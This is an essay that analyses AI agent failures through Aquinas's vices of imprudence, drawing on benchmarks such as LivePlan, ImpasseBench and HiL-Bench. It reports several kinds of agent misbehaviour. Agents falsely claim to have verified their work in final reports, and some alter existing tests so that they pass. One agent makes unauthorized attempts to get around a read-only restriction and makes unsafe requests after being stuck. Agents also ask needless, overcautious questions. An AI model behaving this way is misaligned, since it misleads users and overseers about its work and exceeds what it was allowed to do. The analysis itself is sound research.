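Another of Menon and colleagues' experiments shows why it matters whether the purpose is good. An agent decides the order in which to treat patients in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the most severely ill first instead. An agent that does so receives a high drift score, but Aquinas would hardly call it inconstant, since putting insurance before severity was never a good purpose.

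### Monitoring and correcting a run

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that intervenes only when something seems to be going wrong. A reminder every five steps, by contrast, arrives whether or not the agent needs it. After the model proposes a step and before the harness carries it out, a program checks the trajectory against fixed rules for ten kinds of trouble, such as patching before finding the bug, submitting without validation, looping, and spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase.

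If the agent is skipping a phase or looping, LivePlan blocks the step and adds advice to the context. It can do this up to five times in a row before it lets the agent proceed. For lesser problems, such as a long stretch of reading, it allows the step and adds the advice afterwards. The advice is either a standard message or, at most once every five steps, a recommendation from a second, stronger model. That model suggests only the next step and doesn't write a new plan.

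The researchers compared LivePlan with several alternatives on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software bugs. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | No help | New plan from the stronger model, then a second attempt | Standard messages only | Stronger model every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.76 | 18.79 | 25.00 | 28.79 | 34.09 |
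| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.17 | 18.18 | 18.94 | 26.14 | 28.41 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.50 | 50.38 | 54.17 | 54.54 | 57.95 |

LivePlan did best with every model and raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 5.0 to 11.2 percentage points. When the researchers kept only the Pro tasks on which two unaided runs had the same outcome, the gains shrank to 7.21, 9.86 and 3.42 points, but LivePlan still outperformed the alternatives. It cost at most about $0.26 more per task and sometimes saved money by shortening runs.

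New plans made DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.5 worse, which again shows the harm that a bad plan can do. In one case, the stronger model told the agent to edit a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch, although it had fixed the same bug unaided. (Keeping to a hopeless course is a separate failure, and none of the four vices covers it.)

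Greater constancy does not explain all of LivePlan's success. The standard messages, which mostly tell an agent to get back on course, produced much smaller gains than LivePlan as a whole. The rest of the gain came with advice from a stronger model, which supplies fresh counsel and judgment. With MiniMax-M2.5, LivePlan found a skipped phase in only 1.9% of the Pro tasks, so preventing skipped phases can't explain most of its gain there.

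In the runs that LivePlan turned from failure to success, it eliminated looping in 104 of the 128 trajectories that had looped, but it eliminated phase skipping in only 37 of the 72 that had skipped phases. The final trajectories still followed the plan more closely overall, mainly because agents completed more of the phases and did so in the right order.

In one of the successes, a subgoal had displaced the main task. Without LivePlan, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch for a bug in Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, and then got stuck creating test scripts that wouldn't run. It was still failing when the run ended at step 55. With LivePlan, it got stuck the same way, but at step 22 it received advice to stop testing and look at the main code again. It corrected the patch and submitted it at step 33.

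LivePlan also turned between 2 and 12 successes into failures for each combination of model and benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute nearly all of these to agents that didn't follow correct advice. In another Ansible task, MiniMax-M2.5 received an accurate description of all five parts of the repair at step 14 and began making the edits. It later decided that one of its correct edits was a mistake, reversed it at step 56 and submitted a partial repair.

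This resembles the last stage of inconstancy, in which reason is deceived and rejects what it had rightly accepted. However, there is no sign of a competing attraction in the account, and a mistaken belief about the edit might equally be inconsideration. The advice may also have come too soon. LivePlan intervened because the agent was spending so long reading code, but in the unaided run the same model read code until step 24 and then wrote a working patch.

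## Negligence: leaving undone what was judged right

A person can also fail to carry out a good plan without deciding against it. Suppose a landlord rightly decides to have the boiler inspected before winter. Nobody talks him out of it, and he doesn't spend the money on something else, but winter arrives and he still hasn't called an inspector. Aquinas calls this negligence and treats it in a separate question.

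Article 1 of New Advent's *Question 54. Negligence* defines negligence as a lack of due solicitude, the alert readiness to carry out what one has judged right. Negligence concerns good acts that one ought to do, so a landlord who never repaints his boiler isn't negligent. Aquinas adds that a negligent person may omit the whole act or only some circumstance it requires. A landlord who has the boiler inspected in March, after the cold weather, has omitted the required timing.

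As he did with imprudence, Aquinas asks whether negligence is a special sin or just a name for sin in general. One objector argues that every virtue requires diligence, and another that every sinner neglects whatever would have kept him from sin. Aquinas replies that a vice can be special because of its subject matter, as lust is, or because it affects a special act of reason. Vices of the second kind can occur in any subject matter, since people reason about everything. Negligence is of this kind because it is a lack of solicitude, which is a special act of reason. Aquinas compares it to precipitation, which is a distinct vice even though people can skip counsel in any kind of sin. He also equates diligence with solicitude, because we are more solicitous about what we love (*diligimus*).

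Article 2 places negligence under imprudence partly because of its etymology. Isidore derived "negligent" from *nec eligens*, "not choosing", and choosing the right means belongs to prudence. The etymology fits the landlord, who decided to act but didn't follow through, less well than it fits someone who never decided. Article 3 covers both cases with a broader description, in which a remiss will leaves reason lacking solicitude "in commanding what it should command, or as it should command".

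### Negligence and its neighbours

An objector in article 2 points out that the other three vices already cover counsel, judgment and command, which seems to leave no room for negligence. Aquinas answers that negligence and inconstancy both concern command but have different causes. Something hinders the inconstant man, whereas the negligent man "fails through lack of a prompt will".

He also separates negligence from idleness, laziness and omission, which ordinary speech tends to run together with it.

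| Term | What goes wrong | The landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Reason doesn't command the act, or doesn't command it properly, because the will is remiss | He never gets as far as telling himself to call |
| Inconstancy | Reason stops commanding the act because something else attracts him | He spends the money on a holiday |
| Idleness | He is slow to start carrying out the act | He means to call today, and takes all day to pick up the phone |
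| Laziness | He carries out the act slackly | He calls, but gives up after one engaged tone |
| Omission | The outward act that was due is missing | Nobody inspects the boiler |

Aquinas treats negligence as an inner defect and omission as its effect, which is opposed to justice. A trajectory can show an omission directly, but attributing it to negligence is a claim about why it happened. Idleness and laziness have no close counterpart in a single tool call, because the harness carries out the call and any slowness there is unrelated to the model's reasoning.

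The modern legal sense is different again. In English and American law, a person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person and caused harm by doing so. The court looks at conduct and doesn't need to know whether the defendant's will was prompt. A landlord who eagerly inspects a boiler but does it badly may be negligent in law, though Aquinas would probably look for the fault in his judgment. If the landlord doesn't bother to inspect it and it causes no harm, his tenants have no claim, but he is still negligent in Aquinas's sense.

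### Where checking finished work belongs

Agents often report that a task is finished without having checked it properly. This resembles negligence but is hard to classify, because Aquinas's three acts of reason (counsel, judgment and command) all come before the action is complete. He has no fourth act for checking whether the action worked.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts something as such a check only if a candidate result already exists and the agent then actively obtains outside evidence about at least one of the task's final requirements. Running tests or querying the finished service qualifies, but looking around before starting, debugging along the way, or writing that the result "looks correct" does not.

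One way to fit this into the scheme is to treat stopping as a new action with its own counsel and judgment. An agent that stops without looking has skipped counsel about whether to stop, which is precipitation. An agent that draws the wrong conclusion from a test has judged badly.

Alternatively, the check is part of the work that reason had to command. If an agent has judged that the user needs a tested repair, it hasn't carried out that judgment until it has run the test. Aquinas gives this reading some support in question 47, where he explains solicitude by quoting Augustine, who says in New Advent's text that prudence "keeps most careful watch and ward" so that bad counsel doesn't gradually deceive us. Such a watch would presumably continue during the work.

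The second reading seems right when the user asked for the check or the agent planned it. In their scoring instructions, Jia and colleagues similarly treat a complete absence of verification as a severe failure when the task stresses correctness. If nobody asked for a check and the agent never considered one, the fault is closer to precipitation.

### Absent and shallow checks

Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, mainly describe a way of producing training tasks for agents that work on the command line, but they also studied why such agents fail. They ran each model twice on every task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line problems. A GPT-5.4 agent then assigned each failed trajectory to whichever of nine failure modes had contributed most to the failure. The modes fall into three classes:

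- Execution: disobeying the specification, repeating steps, and not recognising when to stop.
- Coherence: losing context, drifting off the task, and acting against one's own reasoning.
- Verification: stopping prematurely, verifying incorrectly or not at all, and verifying too weakly.

Verification failures were the largest class for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, making up 47% to 60% of each model's failures. Weak verification accounted for 36% of Opus's failures and 10% of GPT's, while absent or incorrect verification accounted for 20% of Opus's and 47% of GPT's. Together these make up 56% of Opus's failures and 57% of GPT's. Since the whole class never exceeded 60%, premature stopping was the main cause of at most about 4% of Opus's failures and 3% of GPT's. These agents typically made a plausible attempt at the whole task and then failed to find out whether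 it had worked.

The split resembles Aquinas's distinction between leaving out a due act and leaving out a due circumstance. An agent that runs no test omits the act, while one that tests only the easiest input performs the act without the required thoroughness. But a shallow check is negligence only if the agent had grounds to think more testing was needed. If the agent wrongly concluded that one easy input was enough, its failure was bad judgment rather than negligence.

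The category of absent or incorrect verification also combines two faults. Hua and colleagues say that GPT tends to skip the check altogether, but a check aimed at the wrong thing would get the same label. In *DeployBench* (2026), which has agents install and run software from research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex chose to stop in 12 of its failed runs, and in all 12 it had first run a meaningful check. Agents checked the wrong target, missed a requirement specific to the task, or ran a weaker test than the benchmark's own. The tasks differ, so both findings could be right, but the 47% probably overstates how often the model ran no check. The *CLI-Universe* figures also come from one AI judge and, since Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, from at most 178 runs per model.

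*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) separates the faults more cleanly. It also used a language model to analyze failed command-line runs, and found that a complete lack of verification was the main problem in only 12.9% of them. In 29.5%, agents relied on a few hand-picked tests of easy cases, and in 42.2% they passed tests they had written themselves but silently skipped part of the instructions.

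An agent's final report is a poor guide to which of these happened. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that Kimi K3 failed while working in a harness called openJiuwen. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. The harness compressed the context in only one of the benchmark's 63 tasks, so the requirements hadn't simply dropped out of the agent's context during long runs.

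*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) seems to contradict this. In two versions of a coding agent, it found unsupported claims of verification in only 22 and 32 of 510 trajectories. But these are shares of all runs rather than of failed ones, and the audit counted a claim as supported if the agent had run a relevant check after its last change to the code, even if the repair was wrong. An agent can run a sensible test, report truthfully that it passed, and still have failed the task. Such an agent may be mistaken, but it isn't negligent. (One AI assistant reviewed the records, so these figures are uncertain too.)

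The best example of a plainly omitted act is in *VISTA* (2026), where agents build web applications from designs. Their instructions tell them to compare each page with a screenshot, a structure file and a description after writing it. The comparison was missing from 73.0% of trajectories. Agents also had to look at the screenshot before writing a page, and in 44.5% of trajectories there is no record that they did. OpenAI's Codex can read images but never opened a screenshot in 71.1% of its trajectories, so inability doesn't explain the omission. The agents followed instructions about which software to build with, so they weren't ignoring the prompt in general.

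### Stopping before the work is done

Some agents stop while much of the task remains. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature conclusion / task incompleteness", a class that covers two different errors. When a model must write a complete plan before acting, the error is omitting a required subtask. When it receives a partly finished trajectory and proposes the next one to three actions, the error is ending before the task is solved.

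Among the 12 models, the error appeared in 2.9% of GPT-5's complete plans and 47.9% of those by InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, a small open model. In the step-by-step setting, rates ranged from 0.8% to 4.4%. The higher rates for complete plans are weak evidence of negligence, because a model that leaves a subtask out of its plan has failed in counsel or judgment and has not yet made a sound decision to neglect. The step-by-step error is closer to negligence, but a model that proposes at most three actions has few chances to stop early. A language model judged all the proposals and nobody executed them, so neither rate measures how often working agents stop early.

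Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, offer a formal rule for premature termination, one of ten failure types that their diagnostic system looks for:

premature termination = ¬goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

Here H is the history of the whole run, and endReq(H) extracts the conditions for finishing, including any required format. The function goalMet then uses a language model to check whether the last output satisfies those conditions. The symbol ¬ means "not", so the run violates the rule when the output fails this check. For example, if a task requires an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, an agent that gives only the explanation has stopped prematurely.

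As written, this rule covers any omission, regardless of whether the agent could have continued or why it stopped. It would therefore include runs that the harness cut off at a step limit and runs where the agent rightly stopped because the task was impossible. Anyone using the rule to diagnose negligence has to exclude these cases by hand.

The diagnosis is also unreliable. Bi and colleagues tested their system on 303 trajectories, each made by inserting a known failure into a successful run. At best, the system identified the right type of failure in 45.87% of them, where one correct guess among several was enough. A language model that only read the trajectory and the list of types scored about 18% to 21%.

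*SkillHorizon* (2026) gives better evidence of agents at work stopping when they could have continued. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of tasks at the 64K workload and 8.1% at the longest, 1M. When it submitted an unsuccessful final answer, it typically had 18.1% of its allowance left at 64K and 96.1% at 1M. In one of the longest tasks, a GPT agent stopped after finishing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. The harness had not yet compressed its context, so compression can't have made it lose the instructions.

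Unused allowance doesn't prove negligence, though, since an agent may stop because it doesn't know what to do next. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle patients' cases, found that 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended when the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. Only 3% of those runs contained no work at all. The paper concludes that agents fail to finish mainly because they don't find the route to the outcome, which would be a failure of counsel or plain inability. However, 233 of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome, and not knowing the next step doesn't justify reporting a case as closed.

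### Whether a trajectory can show the lack of a prompt will

A reader can establish from a trajectory that an act was due, that the agent had the tools and the allowance for it, and that it stopped without doing it. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has labels that narrow the diagnosis. They record whether the agent stopped after a successful check or without any check, whether it dismissed a failed test or ignored it, and whether it had noticed an earlier failure without repairing it. An agent that notices a failure, gives no reason for leaving it and submits anyway looks much more like the landlord than one that dismisses a failed test as unrelated, since dismissing the test is a judgment, good or bad.

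A reader who calls this negligence rather than inconstancy is also claiming that nothing drew the agent away. That claim is much harder to support, because a trained habit can draw an agent away without appearing in the trajectory as a rival goal.

*Back to Basics* (2026) shows that such a habit may not be apparent from an agent's runs. It trained a web agent on short episodes of one or two basic operations, and the agent then stopped early on longer tasks. Its median run fell from 40 steps to 8 on one benchmark and from 100 to 14 on another. Someone who read only those runs would see an agent that gave up for no clear reason. But training had taught it to finish after a few steps, so it arguably had a strong pull toward stopping.

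When the researchers removed the final "done" step from the training episodes, the agent stopped quitting early and usually used all 40 of its allowed actions. It solved 34.4% of tasks in one set, down from 39.2% with the "done" steps, and 22.5% in another, up from 20.3%, but neither difference is statistically clear. An agent that merely keeps going therefore doesn't have solicitude in Aquinas's sense.

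Sometimes a possible hindrance does appear in the text. *Lost in Context* (2026) studied "context anxiety", in which a model's reasoning includes remarks about running out of room. On shortest-path puzzles, traces with such remarks were markedly less accurate, and they were shorter even where the problem needed a longer answer. If the concern caused the model to cut its work short, the failure would be closer to inconstancy, because something hindered the model. But the result is a correlation, and harder puzzles might produce both the remarks and the errors. The word "anxiety" is also no better evidence of a passion than the Replit agent's "panicked".

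The harness matters at least as much as anything in the reasoning text. *SkillHorizon* ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 financial tasks in two agent configurations. It solved 18.0% in the first and 84.0% in the second, and unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to 8. If remissness were a trait of the model, we would expect it in both. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a harness in which the agent sets a goal at the start and keeps it active until the agent has validated the result. Over 12-hour tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's average score from 26.1 to 31.8, but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. The ordinary harness already stopped agents from quitting voluntarily, so the gain came from more than extra time.

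A trajectory can therefore be evidence against negligence, if it reveals a rival or a hindrance, but it can't confirm that the will was remiss. A reader can report at most that the agent omitted an act that was due and that it could have done, and that nothing in the record explains the omission. This can stand in for Aquinas's definition when sorting failures, as long as nobody treats it as a finding about the model's inner state. By this test, the missing page comparisons in *VISTA* count as negligence, but most of the incomplete cases in *BABA-Bench* don't, because failure to find the route explains them.

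A developer can sometimes check an agent's work without knowing why the agent left something undone. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a program outside the model that decides whether a run may end. The agent must submit a certificate that links each required claim to a record of a successful tool call about the right item and date. The program repeats the permitted calculation from those records and lets the agent stop only if every claim passes. This works whether the agent was remiss, distracted or trained to finish early, but someone must be able to list the required claims in advance.

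## Failures outside the four vices: excess persistence, excess caution and deception

Each of Aquinas's four vices is a lack of something that prudence requires, such as counsel or readiness to act. But agents also fail through excess. Some retry a blocked command dozens of times when they should have stopped, and a program that prevents early stopping can't help them. Others ask the user about things that don't need to be settled.

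### Measuring excess persistence

*Knowing When to Stop* describes a run in which Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library. The researchers had made the source folder read-only and assigned it to the administrator account, so the agent couldn't save a repair. The paper's detailed record indicates that by step 13 the agent had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with administrator rights could help, though the paper's opening illustration puts this at step 5. After step 13, the agent made 67 more tool calls, some of them unauthorized attempts to get around the restriction, and stopped only when it reached the 80-step limit.

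The run comes from ImpasseBench, a benchmark that takes 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and breaks their environments. It uses twelve faults, and the right response depends on the fault.

| Kind of fault | Examples | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier (6 faults) | A read-only disk, or a missing package that the agent can't install | Check for a permitted way to recover, then report what help it needs |
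| Verification limit (3) | Test files that the agent can't read | Save useful edits and say what it couldn't verify |
| Temporary fault (2) | A Git command that fails once | Retry and carry on |
| Task mismatch (1) | The reported bug is already absent | Check, then report the mismatch |

An agent will fail tasks with temporary faults if it gives up at the first error, and tasks with persistent barriers if it never acknowledges that it is blocked.

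To separate reasonable effort from over-persistence, the researchers mark the step at which the agent's own evidence becomes sufficient. They call this step t*. In simplified notation, the rule for the faults in the environment is:

t* = the first step t at which F(t) × D(t) × R(t) = 1

Each factor is either 0 or 1. F(t) is 1 once the agent has met the expected failure enough times in a row. D(t) is 1 once it has seen the cause of the failure, such as who owns the folder. R(t) is 1 once it has tried any required recovery step. For a read-only disk, one explicit error is enough. A lost connection to the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works, must produce three errors in a row, because the temporary version of that fault produces two and then clears. Only a missing package requires a recovery step, in which the agent must try and fail to install or download it.

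A program applies these rules to the recorded tool calls and results without using a language model. Reaching t* doesn't prove that the agent has tried every possible repair, so a few more attempts may be sensible, but dozens are harder to justify.

The researchers ran eight models on nearly every combination of task and fault, once with basic tools and once with an added tool for handing the problem to a human, producing 19,371 trajectories. On the six persistent barriers, which need outside help, agents with the basic tools had sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, yet they used up the budget in 33.5%. Every run that used up the budget had reached t*. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could end the run honestly by submitting its work and marking it as unverified.

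The table shows how much the models differed on the persistent barriers. The figures in the third column are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Model | Used up the budget, basic tools | Used up the budget, with handoff tool | Average calls after t*, basic tools | Runs that ended in a handoff when the tool was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 66.0 | 68.9% |
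| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 67.9 | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 59.5 | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 56.2 | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 21.9 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 14.6 | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.5 | 93.7% |

Lack of skill doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 43.1% of tasks in an unbroken environment, the lowest share of any model, but almost never ran to the limit. Haiku solved 59.8% and ran to the limit nine times in ten. *Knowing When to Stop* attributes over-persistence to training that rewards finished tasks, which is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the training.

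Among pairs of runs that both reached t*, the handoff tool cut budget exhaustion from 34.0% to 6.7% and average calls after t* from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs in which an agent asked for something unsafe after t* fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, though shorter runs also leave fewer chances to make such a request. In these pairs, no agent made an unsafe request before it had sufficient evidence that it was stuck. Even with the tool, agents could be slow to stop. On the sqlparse task, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached t* at step 12 but didn't hand the problem over until step 43.

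The tool also caused some premature handoffs. In 816 runs where the sandbox connection failed twice and then recovered, Terra handed over nine tasks and Kimi handed over one. All ten runs ended without a repair. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although the drop was not clearly different from chance in the paper's test.

A timely handoff can still be a poor one. In 35.7% of the handoff reports, the agent only partly described its progress, such as what it had already fixed or tested. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models under test, judged the reports. Leaving out a due part of a report is again a defect, and it could count as negligence if nothing in the record explains it.

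### Pertinacity and softness

Aquinas calls holding on too long pertinacity, but he discusses it 85 questions later, in his treatment of fortitude (New Advent, *Question 138. The vices opposed to perseverance*). He cites Isidore, who describes a pertinacious person as someone who holds on impudently, and Aristotle, who observes that headstrong people stick to their opinions more than they should. The opposite fault is softness, or holding on less than one ought, which the 1920 translation calls "effeminacy". Perseverance lies between the two and means holding on as one ought.

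This scale fits ImpasseBench better than the four vices do. Aquinas calls a thing soft if it gives way to a light touch, but he doesn't call a wall soft for giving way to a battering ram. An agent that abandons a repair because a connection failed twice is soft in this sense. An agent that hands over a repair because only an administrator can unlock the folder is not soft, and one that tries the same folder for another 67 steps is pertinacious.

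Aquinas attributes pertinacity to vainglory, since a man who clings to his own opinion wants to show how excellent he is. An objector concludes that pertinacity must oppose magnanimity, as vainglory does. Aquinas replies that what a vice opposes depends on its kind, not its cause. By the same reasoning, Kimi K2.5's behaviour can have the form of pertinacity even if training for completion, rather than a wish to show excellence, produced it.

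Aquinas's four vices of imprudence include inconstancy, which is dropping a good plan, but not pertinacity, which is clinging to a hopeless one. He classed inconstancy under prudence because the inconstant person's reason rejects what it had rightly accepted. One could argue that pertinacity belongs there too, because the pertinacious person's reason keeps what it should now reject, but Aquinas doesn't make this argument. His principle that every sin involves some defect of reason would cover pertinacity, but only in the broad sense in which it also covers theft.

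### Whether over-persistence is inconsideration

A defender of the four vices could reply that the over-persistent agent is inconsiderate. It has seen that it can't finish alone but carries on as if it hadn't, so it neglects something on which a right judgment depends, which is how article 4 of question 53 defines inconsideration. The decisive fact was also in the agent's context, which was the sign of inconsideration in the shopping experiments.

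Some runs fit this description well. When the sandbox connection dropped early and never came back, 79.3% of the calls Kimi K2.5 made after t* repeated an earlier call from the same period. An agent that keeps sending the same request over a dead connection seems to ignore the replies. Haiku made slightly more calls in the same situation, but only 5.9% were repeats. It kept trying different calls, or at least differently worded ones, so the earlier failures apparently affected what it tried next.

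The effect of the handoff tool also counts against treating all over-persistence as inconsideration. The tool gave agents no new facts about the fault, and they reached t* after 7.5 steps on average with or without it, but with the tool they made less than half as many calls after t*. If they had overlooked the evidence, having another way to end the run shouldn't have mattered so much. However, the tool came with an instruction to hand over persistent infrastructure problems, which may have corrected a bad judgment about what the evidence called for, and the experiment doesn't separate the instruction's effect from the tool's.

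Qwen3-Coder 30B is perhaps a better example of neglected evidence, since it rarely used the handoff tool. The researchers gave it a monitor, a program in the harness that detects when several failures add up to a barrier. The monitor then lists those failures in a reminder, along with a partly completed handoff report. On 102 other tasks, handoffs under persistent barriers rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. After each handoff, a script removed the fault, as an engineer might, and the agent continued. Runs ending in a successful repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

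The reminder contained only what the agent had already seen, so the improvement suggests that the model had failed to put the evidence together. The partly completed report may also have helped. But Qwen usually failed by submitting unverified work without asking for help, so its improvement is little evidence of why Haiku and Kimi ran to the limit.

An agent might also judge correctly that it is stuck and keep going anyway. This would be a failure of command, but neither vice of command describes it, because inconstancy and negligence both involve commanding too little. ImpasseBench can't show how often this happens because its program reads tool calls and results but doesn't record the agent's conclusions. Researchers could pause a run at t* and ask the agent whether it can finish without help, though the question might prompt it to stop.

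Using one label would also hide whether the agent stopped too soon or persisted too long. Terra neglected the possibility that the fault would clear when it handed over a task after two connection errors, while Haiku, which ran to the limit, may have neglected the evidence that the fault wouldn't clear. If both count as inconsideration, a developer who adds a handoff tool will see a single total in which new premature handoffs partly offset the drop in over-persistence. Runs like Kimi's can reasonably count as inconsideration, but a useful classification also has to record that the agent did too much.

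### Slow counsel and needless questions

Counsel can also be excessive. Aquinas holds that haste is further from good counsel than slowness is, but in New Advent's text he doesn't dispute his objector's point that someone who deliberates too slowly may miss the chance to act. Overly slow counsel therefore seems to be a form of imprudence that fits none of the four vices, unlike pertinacity, which has its own name and belongs under a different virtue.

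Excess caution might also be classified as superfluous solicitude, which Aquinas discusses in New Advent's *Question 55. Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance*. He says each season has its own concerns, so a man who worries about the grape harvest in summer has taken up autumn's concern too early. An agent that begins a long task by asking about every later step does something similar. The fit is loose, though, because Aquinas is writing mainly about people who care too much about worldly goods or fear going without them.

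In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both needless questions and silent guessing. They removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" might not define "quick". The agent can question a simulated human, a language model with a list of the gaps. If a question targets a gap, the agent gets the missing information. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

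The benchmark scores the questions in three ways:

- Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions
- Recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps, and four of the questions resolve one gap each. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Low precision is a sign of needless asking, and low recall of guessing.

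| Model | Database tasks: precision | Database tasks: recall | Software tasks: precision | Software tasks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55.3% | 14.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 52.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6% | 59.2% | 47.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 26.3% | 34.6% |

On the software tasks, almost three quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed none of the gaps, and the model still left about two thirds of the gaps unresolved. Limiting the number of questions wouldn't fix this, because the model also needed to ask different ones. The precision scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, since they count any question that isn't about a listed gap as irrelevant, including a sensible request for confirmation before a risky change.

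Asking early would not have helped much either, because most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus the database tasks without tools for exploring the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start is like the man worrying about the grape harvest in summer, and it will often not know what to ask.

Needless asking might also seem to be a form of inconsideration. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, flags questions as redundant if the agent repeats itself or asks for something it has already received, and as unnecessary if the answer was in the task from the start. Both errors can be inconsideration, because the agent had the answer in its context and neglected it.

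Its remaining flag, for excessive cost, applies when an agent asks at least three questions and its work improves too little to justify them. Each question might be sensible and concern something the agent didn't know. Such an agent has taken too much counsel, the fault that Aquinas's objector had in mind, but it hasn't neglected any particular fact. Calling this inconsideration would mean counting "you have done enough" as a neglected fact, and then almost any excess would qualify.

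Whether an agent asks too often depends on the stakes. Suppose a wrong refund costs a company $50 and a question to a supervisor costs $5 of her time. If the supervisor always knows the answer, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. An agent that asks when that chance is only 2% is too cautious, and one that doesn't ask until it reaches 40% is too hasty. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the thresholds implied by models' behavior vary widely, and that model size doesn't predict them. Two models in the Qwen3.5 family differed by 25 percentage points, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38.

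Models also misjudged their own accuracy, so an agent can ask a needless question because it underrates its answers, which is a mistaken judgment, or because it rates them correctly but has a low threshold for asking, which is excess caution. Models made close to the best possible decisions when they reasoned at length and were told the costs, which suggests that much of the excess is correctable. But the tests involved only simple predictions with two possible answers, and agents in real work usually have more options than acting or asking.

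Ask-F1 treats asking too much and asking too little as equally bad, which is a design choice. In these tasks, one unresolved gap makes the agent fail, while a needless question takes somebody a moment to answer. Where questions take little effort and mistakes do serious damage, Aquinas's view that haste is the worse fault of counsel seems right. It is less convincing for an agent that asks fifty questions, since by then the user might as well do the work. DelegationBench found so few unnecessary questions under a written approval rule that they were a minor fault.

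### False reports and gamed tests

A deceptive agent, like the contractor who forges a safety certificate, may deliberate carefully and act promptly, so its failure doesn't fit the four vices. Aquinas makes a similar point in question 55, article 8 (New Advent text), where he says that anger moves suddenly and acts without counsel, whereas craftiness, guile and fraud use counsel, though in a disordered way.

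Aquinas compares craftiness, the use of sham means, to reasoning from false premises that look true, which can lead to a true or a false conclusion. If an agent alters a test so that it passes, the pass is such a premise. It looks like evidence that the bug is gone but isn't, even if the bug happens to be gone. Finishing the user's task is a good end, but it doesn't excuse the method.

A deliberately false report is guile, because it deceives in words, and a gamed test is fraud, because it deceives by deeds. According to question 56, *Of The Precepts Relating To Prudence*, people practice craftiness chiefly in matters of justice, where one person owes something to another. This also fits agents, since a faked test result is wrong mostly because the user was owed an honest one.

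A false statement is guile only if it is meant to deceive, and most audits can't establish that intent. In one part of *Knowing When to Stop*, agents marked their work as verified in 5,674 runs. The researchers found support for 37 of these claims and contradicted 17, so the rate of false claims could be anywhere from 0.30% to 99.35%. Even the 17 contradicted claims might be honest mistakes. If an agent ran the wrong test and relied on the result, its judgment was at fault. Calling the report guile would require some sign that the agent had the truth in its context and wrote the report to hide it, such as reasoning text that plans the false statement.

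Tampering with tests is easier to detect because the change appears in the trajectory. ImpasseBench counts only changes to tests that existed before the run, since an agent may have good reason to revise tests it wrote itself. It found very few cases, nearly all in runs where the agent had continued after t*. A run can therefore begin with over-persistence and end in fraud, and a reader who has to choose a single label will leave one of these failures unrecorded.

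## Whether an agent's failure can be a vice

Calling a gamed test "fraud" or a missing check "negligence" seems to blame the agent. Aquinas blames only beings with a will, and he doesn't treat every lack of prudence as a fault, even in people.

### Absence, privation and contrary act

In question 53, article 1 (New Advent's text), Aquinas separates three meanings of "imprudence". The first is the mere absence of prudence, which involves no sin. The second is a privation, the lack of prudence that someone could and should have had. The third is an act contrary to prudence, as when a man despises the counsel he ought to take.

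A blind man lacks something that belongs to him, so his blindness is a privation, whereas a stone's lack of sight is a mere absence. When a person lacks prudence in the sense of privation, Aquinas traces the fault to their negligence in striving to become prudent. Acting against prudence is a fault in its own right, because nobody can do so without breaking a rule that right reason depends on.

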